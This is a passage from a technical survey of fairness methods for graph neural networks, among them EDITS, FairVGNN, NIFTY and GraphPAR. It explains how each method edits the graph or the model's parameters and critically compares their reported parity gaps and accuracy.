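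a₁ × (similarity of u's and v's features) + a₂ / (number of u's neighbours in v's group)

and the probability of choosing v is proportional to this score. The sampler learns a₁, a₂ and the similarity measure by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lower the training loss. That loss includes a penalty on the demographic parity gap. If a₁ is zero, the rule is the same as FairWalk's, and the example node's two cross-group neighbours each have a probability of 25%.

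Even then, the node wouldn't average over equal numbers of neighbours from each group, because the sampler draws with replacement and discards duplicates, and only two of the node's neighbours are in the other group. Ten draws yield on average about 3.8 different neighbours from the node's own group and 1.9 from the other, so the other group's share is about a third. With twenty draws it falls to about a quarter, close to the original 20%. Adding edges between groups before training gives the sampler more neighbours from the other group to draw.

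Cong and colleagues compared FairSample with three other samplers on Pokec, where the task was to predict whether a user is a student. They trained each with and without the fairness penalty. The table gives demographic parity gaps in points.

| Sampler | Pokec-z by region, no penalty | With penalty | Pokec-n by sex, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GraphSAGE) | 6.6 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
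| Balanced by group (FairWalk's rule) | 6.6 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Learned for accuracy only (PASS) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| FairSample | 5.7 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

Accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 68.5% throughout. Some figures don't change with the penalty, apparently because tuning set it to zero in those cases.

Most of FairSample's reduction in the gap came from the penalty. Without it, FairSample reduced the regional gap by only 0.9 points compared with uniform sampling, and balancing by group made no difference. The small effect for sex makes sense because only 47% of friendships on Pokec-n are between people of the same sex, so the neighbourhoods were already mixed and the gap probably came mostly from the features.

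The sampler mattered more on a LinkedIn network of 40,000 graduates, where the protected attribute was seniority and the task was to identify people suited to work in health care. With the penalty in place, replacing the learned sampler with uniform sampling lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and widened the gap by 4.9 points. Leaving out the added edges had little effect there, but on Pokec-z it widened the regional gap from 1.1 to 1.5 points. Learning the sampler also slowed training, which took 32 seconds on Pokec-z, compared with 22 for uniform sampling.

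## Changing node features and edges before training

FairDrop draws a new random copy of the graph in every epoch, so it has to run alongside training. EDITS, which Dong and colleagues built around their measures of attribute and structural bias, instead changes the features and edges once, and a developer can then train any GNN on the result.

### How EDITS edits a graph

EDITS learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature and a score for each pair of nodes. It multiplies every feature by its weight, which in matrix form is

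X̃ = XΘ

where X holds the original features, one row per node, and Θ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scores fill a revised version, Ã, of the adjacency matrix A. This matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.

For each feature, EDITS lists a node's weighted value, followed by the values after one, two and up to H rounds of blending with its neighbours. It looks for weights and scores that make the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' lists small. Differences in the unblended values measure attribute bias, and differences in the blended values measure structural bias.

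Sorting the values and comparing ranks gives this distance for a single column, but not for lists of several numbers. EDITS instead uses a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, under which the distance equals the largest difference between the groups' averages of f(x), where f can be any function that never changes faster than its input. For the earlier example of five men's and five women's test scores, the best choice is f(x) = x. The averages are 74 and 60.4, and their difference of 13.6 matches the distance calculated from the ranks. If half the men scored 50, the other half scored 90 and every woman scored 70, the plain averages would be equal. The best f would then be the distance from 70, which averages 20 for the men and 0 for the women, so the Wasserstein distance would be 20.

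EDITS trains a small neural network to represent f for each feature. It clips the network's parameters to a narrow range, which limits how fast f can change. This estimates the distance up to an unknown constant factor, which is enough to find changes that reduce the distance.

Training repeats three steps, 500 times for most graphs:

1. Adjust the networks to make the estimated distance L as large as possible.
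2. Adjust the feature weights to reduce L + μ₁ × (squared change in the features) + μ₂ × (sum of the weights).
3. Adjust the edge scores to reduce L + μ₃ × (squared change in the adjacency matrix) + μ₄ × (sum of the scores), and keep the matrix symmetric.

The μ₁ and μ₃ terms keep the edited graph close to the original. The μ₂ and μ₄ terms favour few features and few edges, because real networks are sparse.

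After the last round, EDITS sets the z smallest feature weights to zero, with z chosen in advance, and converts the scores back into edges. It adds an edge between two unconnected nodes if their score exceeds r times the largest increase in the matrix, and deletes an existing edge if its score has fallen by more than r times the largest fall. Suppose r is 0.5, the largest increase is 0.1 and the largest fall is 0.6. An unconnected pair with a score of 0.06 gets an edge, an edge whose score fell from 1 to 0.65 is deleted, and one whose score fell only to 0.75 stays. Because the thresholds are relative, EDITS changes at least one pair if r is below 1 and any score has moved even slightly.

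Halving the test scores would halve the distance, but a GNN can undo this by learning a larger weight for the feature, just as it can undo the shrinkage from averaging. A feature weight set above zero before training therefore only makes the network slower to rely on the feature, while a weight of zero removes it.

Dong and colleagues also prove that blending with neighbours can act as a low-pass filter, which weakens values that differ sharply between neighbours and preserves those that vary smoothly across the graph. Structural bias is then the attribute bias in the smooth part of the features. For example, in a network where 95% of friendships stay within a region, a feature that differs between regions varies smoothly, so it survives message passing.

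### How this differs from optimised pre-processing

EDITS and optimised pre-processing both balance reducing the difference between groups against changing the data. In optimised pre-processing, Calmon and colleagues fix the permitted group difference in advance and look for the solution that changes the overall data least. The analyst learns at once if no solution exists. EDITS includes the group difference in the quantity to minimise, so the analyst sets the penalties and finds out afterwards how much difference is left.

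Both methods limit how much the data can change, which rules out trivial solutions. Without its distortion cap, optimised pre-processing could replace each person's record with a random one. Without μ₁ and μ₃, EDITS could set every feature weight and edge score to zero, which would make the groups identical but the graph useless.

The limits protect individuals to different degrees. Calmon and colleagues cap the expected change separately for every combination of group, features and label. The EDITS penalty is a single sum over the whole matrix, so deleting ten of one person's friendships adds as much to the penalty as deleting one friendship between each of ten separate pairs of people. The method can therefore cut a few people off entirely if that reduces the distance between the groups.

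EDITS also ignores the labels, whereas optimised pre-processing rewrites them. EDITS can therefore be used on graphs where few nodes have labels, and the same edited graph can serve several prediction tasks. But it can't distinguish useful features from useless ones. If weekly hours and eye colour differed equally between the groups, EDITS would not favour keeping weekly hours. Any difference between the groups in the recorded labels also remains, and a GNN will still be trained to reproduce it from the remaining features.

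EDITS uses the same feature weights for everyone, so a developer can apply them to a new person without knowing that person's group. Optimised pre-processing needs the group to transform a new person's data. The edge scores in EDITS cover only nodes that were in the graph during the optimisation, and the method needs to know each node's group.

Unlike optimised pre-processing, EDITS can handle many numerical features, but the number of edge scores it learns grows with the number of node pairs. For German Credit, which has 1,000 clients and 27 features, it learns 27 feature weights and 499,500 edge scores. The problem is also not convex, because the networks and the edits push L in opposite directions, so EDITS is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

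### What EDITS achieved

Dong and colleagues edited six graphs and trained three kinds of GNN on each. They tuned EDITS only on the two bias measures, without using any GNN's predictions. The table gives the results for a GCN, with gaps in points.

| Graph and protected attribute | Fall in attribute bias | Fall in structural bias | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
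| German Credit, sex | 62% | 66% | 43.14 | 2.04 | 74.46 | 71.01 |
| Credit Defaulter, age | 77% | 47% | 12.93 | 9.13 | 73.62 | 70.16 |
| Recidivism, race | 59% | 53% | 7.89 | 5.39 | 86.91 | 85.96 |
| Pokec-z, region | 23% | 10% | 5.70 | 2.74 | 67.83 | 67.38 |
| Pokec-n, region | 22% | 14% | 3.36 | 0.91 | 63.24 | 61.82 |
| UCSD34 (Facebook), sex | 9% | 7% | 1.27 | 0.27 | 63.33 | 62.43 |

This gap and the equal opportunity gap both narrowed in all 18 combinations of graph and GNN.

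The bias measures were a poor guide to how much the parity gap would narrow. On Credit Defaulter, attribute bias fell by 77% but the parity gap fell by only 29%. On the Facebook network, the bias measures fell by less than 10% and the gap by 79%, though the gap was small to begin with. Dong and colleagues take the fall in both as support for their measures, but the results support using them only to predict whether the gap will narrow, not by how much.

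The German Credit result needs the same caution as FairGB's. The edited GCN had an F1 score of 82.4, but about 70% of the clients are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have the same score (2 × 0.7/1.7 ≈ 0.824). The GCN's AUC of 71 shows that it still ranked clients better than chance, but it may have approved nearly all of them at the usual cut-off.

In a sensitivity test on German Credit, Dong and colleagues found that the gap narrowed sharply only when both the features and the edges could change. Setting the penalty μ₁ to 100 kept the features almost unchanged and left a gap of 35.3 points. Setting μ₃ to 100 kept the edges almost unchanged and left a gap of 34.2 points. Lowering both penalties brought the gap below 4 points, but F1 fell from about 82 to between 76 and 79. The results were fairly stable for penalties between 0.001 and 0.1. In a separate test on two real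 and two artificial graphs, editing only the edges narrowed the gap more than editing only the features did.

EDITS can handle more than two groups by summing the squared distances between every pair of groups. On an artificial graph with three groups, this cut both bias measures by roughly half or more for each pair. AUC stayed at 67.1%, and F1 fell from 64.5 to 62.9.

### EDITS in other researchers' tests

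Two later papers used EDITS as a baseline: *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) and *MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024). The table compares the parity gaps of a GCN on the two credit graphs.

| Test by | German Credit, plain | German Credit, EDITS | Credit Defaulter, plain | Credit Defaulter, EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
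| Dong and colleagues | 43.1 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Song and Palanisamy | 31.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Merchant and Castillo | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

EDITS narrowed the gap in all six comparisons, but the gap before EDITS was applied varied eightfold on German Credit. Merchant and Castillo attribute the difference mainly to two choices. They split the data so that every node appears in the training, validation or test set and each set has the same mix of labels. They also report each model as it was at the end of training, rather than the version that did best on the validation set.

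Their test set for German Credit has 200 clients, so the smaller group has at most 100 members. One changed prediction in that group moves the gap by a point or more. The improvement from 5.2 to 3.6 points therefore amounts to one or two changed predictions per run. A gap of 43 points can't come from such noise, but it seems to depend on how the researchers set up the training.

EDITS didn't always help in these tests. On Penn94, a Facebook network of 41,000 users, it widened GraphSAGE's gap between the sexes from 3.8 to 5.1 points while raising AUC from 83.8% to 85.4%. Only 52% of edges on Penn94 join people of the same sex, so there was little structural bias to remove. In Song and Palanisamy's tests, EDITS widened GraphSAGE's gap on Recidivism from 4.4 to 6.8 points.

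Song and Palanisamy also report accuracy, so correct rejections can be counted. On German Credit, the plain GCN correctly identified about 15 bad risks per 100 clients, and the GCN trained on the EDITS version identified about 9. Part of the narrower gap therefore came from approving more people.

EDITS ran out of memory on Merchant and Castillo's version of Pokec-z, which has 67,000 users. Dong and colleagues had used a sample of 7,659. The method probably ran out of memory because it stores a score for every pair of nodes. For 67,000 users, that matrix has about 4.5 billion entries, which take up 18 gigabytes at four bytes each, before the optimiser stores anything else.

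### Rebuilding the edges from an embedding

Merchant and Castillo's pre-processing method, PFR-AX, is based on the idea that equally deserving people should end up with similar data, whichever group they belong to. It builds on pairwise fair representations (PFR), which Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum designed for tabular data. The A and X stand for the adjacency matrix and the node features.

PFR builds two similarity graphs, both separate from the network itself. One links each person to the k people whose features, excluding the protected attribute, are most similar. Each link has weight e^(−d²/t), where d is the distance between the two people and t is a scale setting, so closer neighbours count for more. This graph preserves the information in the data.

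The other graph encodes the fairness judgement. PFR ranks the members of each group separately on one variable, such as the size of the loan they asked for, and cuts each ranking into bands. It then links every person to everyone in the same band of the other group. If PFR used five bands for the test scores of the five men and five women, it would link each man to the woman of the same rank. The man who scored 60 would be linked to the woman who scored 40, because both came last in their group. The disparate impact remover replaces the two scores in each of these pairs with their midpoint.

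PFR then gives each person u a new list of numbers x̃ᵤ by minimising

(1 − α) × Σ ‖x̃ᵤ − x̃ᵥ‖² × (link between u and v in the feature graph) + α × Σ ‖x̃ᵤ − x̃ᵥ‖² × (link between u and v in the fairness graph)

Both sums run over all pairs of people. Each link brings the two people it connects closer together, and α sets the weight of the fairness graph. Placing everyone at the same point would make both sums zero, so a constraint requires the new columns to have unit length and be uncorrelated. The new columns no longer measure income or loan size, so they are as hard to interpret as the learned representations described earlier.

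The edges need an extra stage, because PFR works on lists of numbers. PFR-AX first calculates a DeepWalk embedding of the network. This reflects how much more often short random walks from one node reach another than the second node's number of connections would predict. It applies PFR to the embedding, which moves people in the same band of different groups closer together. A procedure called EmbeddingReverser then builds a new network from an empty one:

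1. For a node u that had δ edges in the original network, find its δ nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding.
2. For each neighbour v on that list, check whether u is also on v's list, whose length is v's own original number of edges.
3. If so, connect u and v.
4. Stop adding edges to a node once it has as many as it had originally.
5. Go through all the nodes repeatedly, until the network has its original number of edges or a set number of rounds has passed.

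Suppose Anna had three friends, and her three nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding are Ben, Carla and David. Ben had two friends, and Anna is one of his two nearest neighbours, so they get an edge. Carla had one friend, and her nearest neighbour is someone else, so she and Anna don't get one. Because each person must be among the other's nearest neighbours, nodes can end up with fewer edges than before. The limit on each node's edges preserves who is well connected and who is isolated, so the mix of neighbours changes more than their number. FairDrop, by contrast, leaves many nodes with far fewer edges, and EDITS has no rule about the number of edges per node.

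PFR uses no labels, so it relies on the ranking variable to measure how deserving each person is. Lahoti and colleagues had used a commercial provider's risk scores. Merchant and Castillo had no such scores for their graphs, so they chose the loan amount for German Credit, the highest bill in six months for Credit Defaulter and spoken language for Pokec-z. Languages have no natural order from less to more deserving, and it is unclear why two people who asked for similarly large loans should be equally good risks. If the variable is a bad measure of merit, PFR gives similar representations to people who are not similarly deserving.

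The rebuilt network also includes some false friendships and omits some real ones. This may be acceptable for training a classifier, but the network would mislead anyone using it to study how people connect.

PFR is limited to medium-sized graphs because it requires an eigenvalue decomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A graph with twice as many nodes therefore takes about eight times as long. On Pokec-z, PFR took 47 minutes, while EmbeddingReverser and training the GNN each took less than five minutes.

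### Moving one group's connections towards the other's

Optimal transport can repair edges the same way it repairs feature values. *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Laclau, Redko and colleagues, 2020) treats a person's row of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each friend and a 0 for everyone else, as that person's features.

The remaining steps are those of total repair, which matches people across the groups at the lowest total distance and blends each matched pair. For rows of zeros and ones, the squared distance between two people is the number of others who are friends with only one of them. If the groups are of equal size, and a woman who is friends with Ana and Ben is matched with a man who is friends with Ben and Carl, both get a full edge to Ben and half an edge each to Ana and Carl. Laclau and colleagues can then feed the repaired matrix into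 any method that learns node embeddings.

They use a theorem about two ratios to justify working with people instead of pairs. Both ratios equal 1 under perfect fairness. The ratio for people compares how often the two groups receive predicted edges. The ratio for pairs compares predicted edges between groups with those within groups, as the dyadic parity gap does. If the groups are the same size and there are more edges within groups than between them, the ratio for pairs is never higher than the ratio for people.

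Giving both groups the same number of edges doesn't guarantee that predicted edges will be fair. If the model predicts 30% of possible edges within each group and 10% of those between groups, both groups receive the same number of edges, so the ratio for people is 1. But edges between groups are only a third as likely as edges within them, so the ratio for pairs is 0.33. The repair avoids this problem by matching the distribution of the two groups' whole rows, not just their totals. Men and women are then equally likely to be connected to any given person, so edges between groups are as likely as edges within them.

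Blending rows can separate people who had similar friends if their partners in the other group differ. Laclau and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving apart people whose original connections were alike, whom they find by linking each node to the three nodes with the most similar rows. A setting λ controls the balance between this individual fairness and fairness between groups. The penalty preserves people's relative positions, whereas the cap in optimised pre-processing limits how much each record changes. For more than two groups, the method moves all the rows to a barycentre. In tests on artificial and real networks, it gave explicit control over the balance between the two kinds of fairness and accuracy.

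### Masking features by distance correlation

The bias measures in EDITS treat each feature separately. Song and Palanisamy's method, MAPPING, instead uses distance correlation, which can handle any number of features and protected attributes together. Distance correlation compares every pair of people and measures whether pairs that are far apart in their features also tend to be far apart in their protected attributes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 0 means independence.

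In the earlier example of two tests on which only the men's scores match, each test on its own has a Wasserstein distance and a distance correlation of zero. Together, the two tests have a distance correlation with sex of 0.28 by the formula that Song and Palanisamy use.

MAPPING edits the features first, in two stages. The masking stage deletes the protected attributes and two kinds of column:

- columns whose own distance correlation with the protected attributes is very high, for example above 0.7;
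- columns that are both among the most closely related to the protected attributes (say, the top 20%) and among the least closely related to the label.

The second rule uses the labels to keep columns that help prediction, which EDITS can't do. The masking works column by column, so it would keep both tests in the example. The next stage handles the columns together. It learns a weight for each remaining feature, much like EDITS, and penalises the joint dependence between the weighted features and the protected attributes. It also trains an adversary, a second model that predicts each person's group, and adjusts the weights to make the adversary fail.

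To edit the graph, MAPPING trains a one-layer GCN with an adjustable weight on every edge. The training loss combines the usual prediction error with a penalty for dependence between predictions and protected attributes. MAPPING then deletes every edge whose weight is below a threshold, such as 0.65 on German Credit, and never adds edges. Any GNN can use the edited graph, but which edges remain depends on the particular GCN and label used in this step.

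With a GCN on German Credit, MAPPING narrowed the gap from 31.4 points to 4.5, about the same as EDITS. It left smaller gaps than EDITS on Credit Defaulter (1.4 points against 5.3) and Recidivism (2.8 against 7.2), and the GCN was slightly more accurate with MAPPING than without it on both graphs. On German Credit, the model again correctly identified fewer bad risks, about 7 per 100 clients, down from about 15. When Song and Palanisamy protected sex and age together on that graph, the gap fell from 36.2 to 9.3 points for sex and from 28.6 to 4.9 for age.

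Nearly all of MAPPING's benefit on German Credit came from editing the features. The gap was 5.9 points with only the feature edits and 25.7 with only the edge edits. In Dong and colleagues' tests of EDITS, editing the edges mattered more. One likely reason is that EDITS can add edges as well as remove them, whereas MAPPING pruned only a small share of the edges on German Credit.

Song and Palanisamy also considered privacy. An organisation might publish a graph without people's protected attributes, but an attacker who knows them for a few people could train a GNN to infer everyone else's. On artificial graphs, simple edits to the features and edges lowered the accuracy of such attacks by about 10%.

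### Adding repaired features and biased dropout to a fair GNN

Pre-processing can also supplement a method that acts during training. *Fair graph representation learning* (Franco, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) starts from NIFTY, which trains a GNN to give a node nearly the same representation when its protected attribute flips, its other features change slightly or some of its edges disappear. The paper adds one change to the features and one to the edges.

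For the features, Franco and colleagues train an autoencoder before the GNN. This network compresses each person's features into a hidden list of numbers, then rebuilds the features from that list. Its loss combines the rebuilding error with the distance between the two groups' average hidden lists. The rebuilding step only multiplies and adds, so equal hidden averages give the rebuilt features equal averages too. The spread of the rebuilt features can still differ between groups, as with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. To target the equal opportunity gap instead, Franco and colleagues compare the averages only among people with a positive label.

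For the edges, the method modifies the random dropout that NIFTY already uses. If the share of same-group edges among those kept exceeds a limit ρ, it swaps some of them for dropped cross-group edges. For example, if a graph has 90 edges within groups and 10 between them, and dropout keeps 45 and 5, only five more cross-group edges are available, so the swap can lower the same-group share from 90% only to 80%. FairDrop has the same difficulty in strongly divided networks. The swap keeps the total at 50 edges, so the graph is no sparser than after ordinary dropout.

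On Credit Defaulter, the two additions together reduced NIFTY's parity gap from 57 points to 5 and raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. On Bail, the gap fell from 31 points to 3, but accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When Franco and colleagues selected the settings by AUC instead of accuracy, AUC on Bail fell from 70% to 60%. The results were similar in a harder test than most graph methods face, where the model had to classify nodes it had not seen during training, including whole new parts of the graph.

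Before the additions, NIFTY has surprisingly large gaps in these tests, up to 81 points on Pokec, which left a lot of room for improvement. The main comparison also adds the autoencoder, which is ordinary pre-processing, and the dropout, which acts during training, at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

### Replacing the graph with a small synthetic one

Graph condensation replaces a large graph with a much smaller artificial one, so that a GNN trains faster and performs almost as well. The small graph can inherit or amplify the group differences in the original. In *FairGC*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during condensation.

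FairGC first fixes the number of artificial nodes, usually at 5% of the number in the original graph. It gives them labels and protected attributes in the same proportions as in the original data. It copies features from a sample of real nodes, then adjusts them so that a small network without message passing can predict the labels well. Finally, it connects artificial nodes with similar features.

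The published equations match the proportions of labels and of groups separately, but do not specify how the two combine. For the ten job applicants, the equations require six hired applicants and five women. Three of the hired applicants could be women, which would close the gap in the data, or two could be, which would preserve it. Assigning labels and groups independently would have the same effect as reweighing, while copying their combinations from the original data would reproduce its discrimination. This choice matters because none of the losses that FairGC minimises contains a fairness term.

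FairGC also includes its own model, which adds information about the overall shape of the small graph to each node's features. For the first 40 epochs, the model trains on softened labels, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0.

On Pokec-n with gender as the protected attribute, FairGC had a parity gap of 0.4 points and an accuracy of 70.9%. GCond, an earlier condensation method that ignores fairness, had a gap of 6.0 points and an accuracy of 69.4%. Gao and colleagues then removed parts of FairGC to find out what produced the improvement. Removing the condensation step widened the gap on Pokec-n to only 0.5 points, while removing the special model widened it to 6.0 points. Condensation made more difference on Pokec-z with region as the protected attribute, where removing it widened the gap from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

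FairGC without its special model matches GCond to two decimal places in accuracy and both gaps on five of the six tests. That version therefore seems to be GCond itself, with both parts of FairGC removed. If so, the experiments never include an ordinary GNN trained on FairGC's artificial graph, and the only evidence for the graph as a pre-processing method is the modest benefit it brings to FairGC's own model.

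## Debiasing the parameters of a graph model

Other methods, like part of FairGC, act on the model instead of the data. Some limit its parameters, the numbers a GNN learns during training, and others add a few parameters to a trained model.

### Why clean inputs may not be enough

A GNN's weights can enlarge any difference between the groups that remains in the inputs. Yang, Fu and Li (2025), in *Towards Fair Graph Prompting*, express this as a limit for each layer:

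difference after the layer ≤ γ × (difference before it) + r

The difference is the distance between the two groups' average representations. Each layer multiplies the upper limit on this difference by γ, which grows with the size of the layer's weights, and then adds r, which covers any difference introduced by the edges and the non-linear function. If γ is 1.5, r is 0.1 and the features start with a difference of 0.2, the limit is 0.4 after one layer and 0.7 after two. If a developer cleans the features until the difference is zero, the limit after two layers is still 0.25.

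Message passing can also change which features correlate most strongly with the group. A feature that averages 0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of only 0.10 with the group. After each node averages ten neighbours, nine of them from its own group, the correlation rises to about 0.24, because averaging removes most of the random variation. The correlation rises much less for a feature whose values are already similar among neighbours.

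Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, tested whether it matters that message passing can change how strongly features correlate with a sensitive attribute. They ranked the features of German Credit by their correlation with sex, once before message passing and once after it. Deleting the top four features in the first ranking reduced a GCN's parity gap from 35.2 points to 11.4 and its AUC from 74.1% to 73.8%. Deleting the top four in the second reduced the gap to 8.3 points and AUC to 72.8%. On Credit Defaulter, message passing barely changed the correlations, and either ranking reduced the gap only from 12.9 points to 12.0.

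The German Credit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The second ranking also did better for a network without message passing (6.6 points against 8.3), although how features correlate after averaging should not affect such a network. The dataset has 1,000 clients, and the plain GCN had a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, so the difference between the rankings may be chance.

### Masking features and capping their weights

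Wang and colleagues' method, FairVGNN, learns which features to hide while the GNN trains. EDITS also learns a weight for each feature, but it fixes them before training. FairVGNN repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. A generator holds a probability p of keeping each feature. It draws ten random masks, each of which deletes some features for everyone.
2. The GNN computes representations from the masked features, and a classifier learns to predict the labels from them.
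3. An adversary learns to guess each node's group from the same representations.
4. The generator adjusts its probabilities so that the adversary's answer moves towards 50% for every node. A penalty discourages it from hiding too much.
5. FairVGNN caps the weights in the GNN's first layer.

The adversary works on representations that have already passed through the graph, so the generator can respond to features that reveal the group only after averaging. Wang and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches its best possible solution, without the penalty on masking, the demographic parity gap is zero. Adversarial training is often unstable and may not get there, which is why they added the caps. For a weight W attached to feature j, the cap is

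|W| ≤ ε × pⱼ

If ε is 0.1, a feature that the generator keeps 90% of the time can have weights between −0.09 and 0.09, and one that it keeps 10% of the time can have weights between −0.01 and 0.01. A weight of −0.05 on the second feature therefore becomes −0.01.

For a one-layer GNN, Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the groups' average representations is (2χ − 1) × W × (difference in average features), where χ is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own group. When χ is 90%, the first factor is 0.8, the same shrinkage as in the earlier averaging example. Smaller weights W therefore reduce the difference. The limit they derive from this holds as printed only if the features all differ in the same direction; otherwise it needs absolute values. It also ignores variation within groups. The classifier that follows has no caps, so it can scale the representations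 back up. The caps probably work mostly by making leaking features small relative to the others.

The table gives the results for a GCN, averaged over five runs. Bail is the graph of defendants that other papers call Recidivism.

| Graph | Parity gap, plain | Parity gap, FairVGNN | AUC, plain | AUC, FairVGNN | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 35.2 | 1.7 | 74.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
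| Credit Defaulter | 12.9 | 5.0 | 73.9% | 71.3% | 73.7% | 78.0% |
| Bail | 7.4 | 6.5 | 87.1% | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

Accuracy and F1 together show that FairVGNN identified fewer risky borrowers than the plain GCN on both credit graphs. On German Credit, the GCN correctly identified about 11 of the 30 or so bad risks per 100 clients, and FairVGNN about 1.5. On Credit Defaulter, the number of defaulters correctly identified fell from about 14 to 4 per 100 clients. Accuracy rose there only because most people repay, so a model that predicts repayment for almost everyone is right 78% of the time.

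*FairGSE* (2025) describes this as a general problem with fair GNNs and calls it the FPR shortcut, after the false positive rate, which neither the parity gap nor the equal opportunity gap captures. Its proposed remedy reweights the edges to maximise a measure of the graph's structural disorder. This achieved competitive accuracy and fairness gaps without a large rise in false positives.

Wang and colleagues also tested FairVGNN with parts removed. Without masks or caps, the GCN's gap on German Credit was 7.7 points, compared with 35.2 for the plain GCN, so most of the improvement came from the remaining adversarial training. Adding only masks reduced the gap to 3.2 points, adding only caps reduced it to 5.6, and adding both reduced it to 0.8 in this set of runs. On Bail, the four versions' gaps ranged only from 6.5 to 8.3 points.

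### Normalising each layer's weights

Capping the weights of particular features requires knowing which features leak the protected attribute. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced NIFTY, which limits the weights for all features at once. NIFTY also uses the training goal described earlier, that a node's representation should barely change when its protected attribute flips. The total loss weights that goal at 0.6 and ordinary prediction at 0.4.

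In the GNNs they consider, a layer computes

new representation of u = σ(W_a × u's representation + W_n × sum of its neighbours' representations)

The spectral norm of W_a is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. NIFTY divides W_a by its spectral norm in every layer, so the stretch is never more than 1. Flipping a yes-or-no attribute changes the input by exactly 1, which leads to the bound

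‖representation after the flip − representation before‖ ≤ ‖W_a¹‖ × ‖W_a²‖ × … × ‖W_aᴷ‖

for a network with K layers. If two layers have norms of 3 and 2, flipping the attribute can move the representation by up to 6. After normalisation the limit is 1.

The proof leaves out the neighbours' contribution on the grounds that training rarely drops an edge. This is harmless in a one-layer network, where flipping one person's attribute doesn't change the neighbours' inputs, but it matters once there is a second layer. Suppose every node has a single number, W_a is 1, W_n is 0.5 and a node has ten neighbours. In the first layer, flipping the node's attribute changes its number by 1 and each neighbour's by 0.5. In the second, the node's number changes by 1 through its own input and by 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 through its neighbours, so the total change is 3.5, above the supposed limit of 1. This can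 happen in NIFTY because it doesn't normalise W_n.

The bound also covers only the protected column itself. Flipping the attribute does not change a person's occupation or friends, so a model trained without the column would pass the test perfectly and could still have a large parity gap. NIFTY's small weights also dampen the response to proxies, which deleting the column would not do, but the bound provides no guarantee for proxies.

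Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY with five GNNs on three graphs. They measured the share of test predictions that changed when they flipped the sensitive attribute. For a GCN on German Credit, this share fell from 21.4% to 1.1%, the parity gap from 41.9 points to 15.1 and AUC from 74.0% to 70.3%. Across all 15 combinations, the parity gap fell by 44% on average but widened in two, including GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where it rose from 1.8 points to 6.4.

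They write that NIFTY doesn't sacrifice predictive performance. However, AUC fell in 12 of the 15 combinations, and in the worst case it fell by almost ten points. For a GCN on Recidivism, they separated the two parts of the method:

| Version | Predictions changed by flip | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 9.0% | 8.5 | 86.5% |
| Normalised weights only | 2.6% | 5.9 | 80.0% |
| New training goal only | 1.6% | 4.3 | 84.8% |
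| Both | 0.8% | 3.2 | 81.4% |

The normalised weights account for most of the lost AUC and improve fairness less than the training goal does. This makes sense, because dividing a whole matrix by one number weakens useful features as much as leaking ones. Wang and colleagues compared this normalisation with their caps in FairVGNN. For GraphSAGE on German Credit, the gap was 1.4 points with the caps and 3.7 with spectral normalisation. For a different GNN on Credit Defaulter, normalisation gave the smaller gap, 2.6 against 4.9, but the 4.9 matches FairVGNN's main result for GraphSAGE. The main result for the GNN named in that comparison is 2.9, which would make the two methods about equal.

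A model can also limit differences between groups in the averaging step of propagation, whatever its weights are. In FairProp, Kariotakis and Konar require the groups' average representations to be equal during this step and can add a penalty on variation within each group. They report good trade-offs in node classification, link prediction and node regression even without the penalty.

### Adapting a model that is already trained

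FairVGNN and NIFTY train a GNN for one task and one protected attribute. But developers increasingly pre-train a graph model once, without labels, and reuse it for several tasks. A common approach is to hide some edges and train the model to predict them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness*, found that three pre-trained models had larger gaps on the Pokec graphs than an ordinary GCN. Retraining the model for every combination of task and attribute would defeat the purpose of pre-training.

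Their method, GraphPAR, freezes the model and trains a small adapter between it and the classifier. The adapter squeezes a node's representation into fewer numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands it again. Training it takes three steps:

1. Average the frozen model's representations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, α, is a direction that points from one group to the other.
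2. For each node with representation h, consider all the points h + t × α, where t lies between −ε and ε. These stand for the same person with more or less of the group's characteristics.
3. Train the adapter so that its output stays useful for predicting the label and changes little along this line.

One version, RandAT, draws random points on the line and trains the classifier to give them all the node's label. The other, MinMax, finds the sampled point that moves the adapter's output furthest and trains the adapter to shrink that distance.

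To check α, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each node's group from its representation. As they moved every node further along α, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, because all the nodes came to look like members of the same group. Moving the nodes the same distance at an angle to α reduced accuracy less.

#### How the guarantee works

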